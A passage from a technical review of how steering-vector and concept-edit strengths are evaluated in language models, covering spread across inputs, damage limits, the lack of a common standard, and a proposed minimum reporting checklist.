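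An average without a measure of spread can hide inputs on which the edit has the opposite effect. An average gain of 0.2 could mean that every answer improved by 0.2, or that 60% improved by 1 and 40% got worse by 1. Braun, Eickhoff, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven produced a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often negative. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, also found large differences between inputs, some of which came from biases unrelated to the concept.

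The type of spread matters too. Yang and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for SteerScope's curves by resampling the concepts 5,000 times. These intervals indicate how much the average might change with another set of concepts, but they don't cover differences between training runs. There can also be many individual failures even when the interval is narrow.

Using a single strength for several targets can also hide variation among them. When Zhou and colleagues used one strength for all seven combinations of attributes on MDLM, the uniform edit lost an average of 9.1 percentage points of confidence compared with separate tuning, and 50.9 points in the worst case. The adaptive edit lost 0.6 points on average and 3.2 in the worst case.

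Exceptions to a damage limit can distort a comparison even when the evaluator discloses them. Zhou and colleagues generally required a perplexity below 100 and at least half of the unedited fluency. But on MDLM and SEDD, two models of the same size, they exempted edits that add a vector directly to the activations from the perplexity limit, saying that these edits always produce high perplexity. The SEDD averages don't fit that reason, since the difference of means had a perplexity of 73 on single attributes, compared with 309 on MDLM. The exemption lets the selection rule favour stronger edits with worse text, so these baselines may look more damaging than they need to be. If no strength met the limit, it would have been clearer to report that.

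### Is there a common standard?

Researchers have no common standard for choosing or reporting the strength of a concept edit. *SteeringControl* (2025) notes that studies differ in their datasets, how they extract directions and how they define the same behaviour, which makes reliable comparison difficult. AXBENCH comes closest to a shared test. Yang and colleagues reuse its judge prompts and combined score but change the rule for selecting the strength.

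Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, recommend evaluating steering with baselines, test prompts that resemble real use, and scores that are comparable across behaviours, and examining the probabilities the model assigns as well as the text it samples. When they evaluated contrastive activation addition this way, it worked less well than earlier reports had suggested. They also recommend stating explicitly which properties an edited output must have to count as a success.

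Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, recommend measuring damage with small versions of popular benchmarks and with perplexity on high-quality text. They caution that some increases in perplexity are part of the intended effect, since a model steered away from toxic language should assign higher perplexity to toxic text. They also encourage researchers to look for and publish cases where their methods fail.

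This advice would improve most evaluations. But it doesn't specify a unit of strength, a grid, a rule for selecting the operating point or a limit on damage, so two researchers could follow it and still publish results that aren't comparable.

### A minimum report

The evidence supports publishing a short list of items with any edited language model. The example entries below describe an invented edit that makes answers more formal.

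| Item | Example entry | Problem if it is missing |
|--|--|--|
| Unit | α times a vector of length 1; mean activation norm 120 | Nobody can convert the dose to another layer or model |
| Grid | α from 0 to 60 in steps of 6 | A peak may only be the edge of the grid |
| Layer | After layer 16 of 32; also tested 8 and 24 | The same α can do nothing or too much elsewhere |
| Edited positions | Every generated token, but not the prompt | The total dose is unknown |
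| Separate curves | Formality, relevance, fluency and exam accuracy at every α | One measure can improve while another collapses |
| Spread | Results by topic, and the share of answers that became less formal | The average can hide reversals |
| Random directions | Ten vectors of length 1 at the chosen α | Any large push might have the same effect |
| Reversed sign | The same grid with negative α | Disruption can pass for control |
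| Prompting baseline | Best of five wordings | The edit may be unnecessary |
| Selection data | 100 prompts for tuning and 200 others for the final test | The score may be partly luck |
| Damage threshold | At most 3 points of exam accuracy, the largest loss that users in a survey accepted | Readers cannot tell whether the limit suits their use |

Not counting the exam questions, this report requires about 5,200 answers: 2,100 for the sweep in both directions, 2,000 for the random vectors, 700 for the prompts, and 400 to compare the chosen strength with the unedited model. Zhou and colleagues generated 4,000 texts per method for each combination of attributes, so this number is realistic for a research project. Someone with a smaller budget could test fewer strengths or random vectors and state this in the report.

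The final test should also include at least one kind of input that wasn't used for tuning, such as another language, and some tasks that the unedited model already does well. Kelkar and colleagues needed only 16 factual questions to check that two of their personas hadn't made Qwen deny obvious facts. But even with no errors in 16 questions, the true error rate could be as high as 17%.

For a classifier, the unit of strength is λ together with the probe's scale and training penalty, and the damage curves need a separate line for each class. A classifier has no prompt to serve as a baseline, so the simplest substitute is to shift the desired class's logit directly and check whether the concept edit does better.
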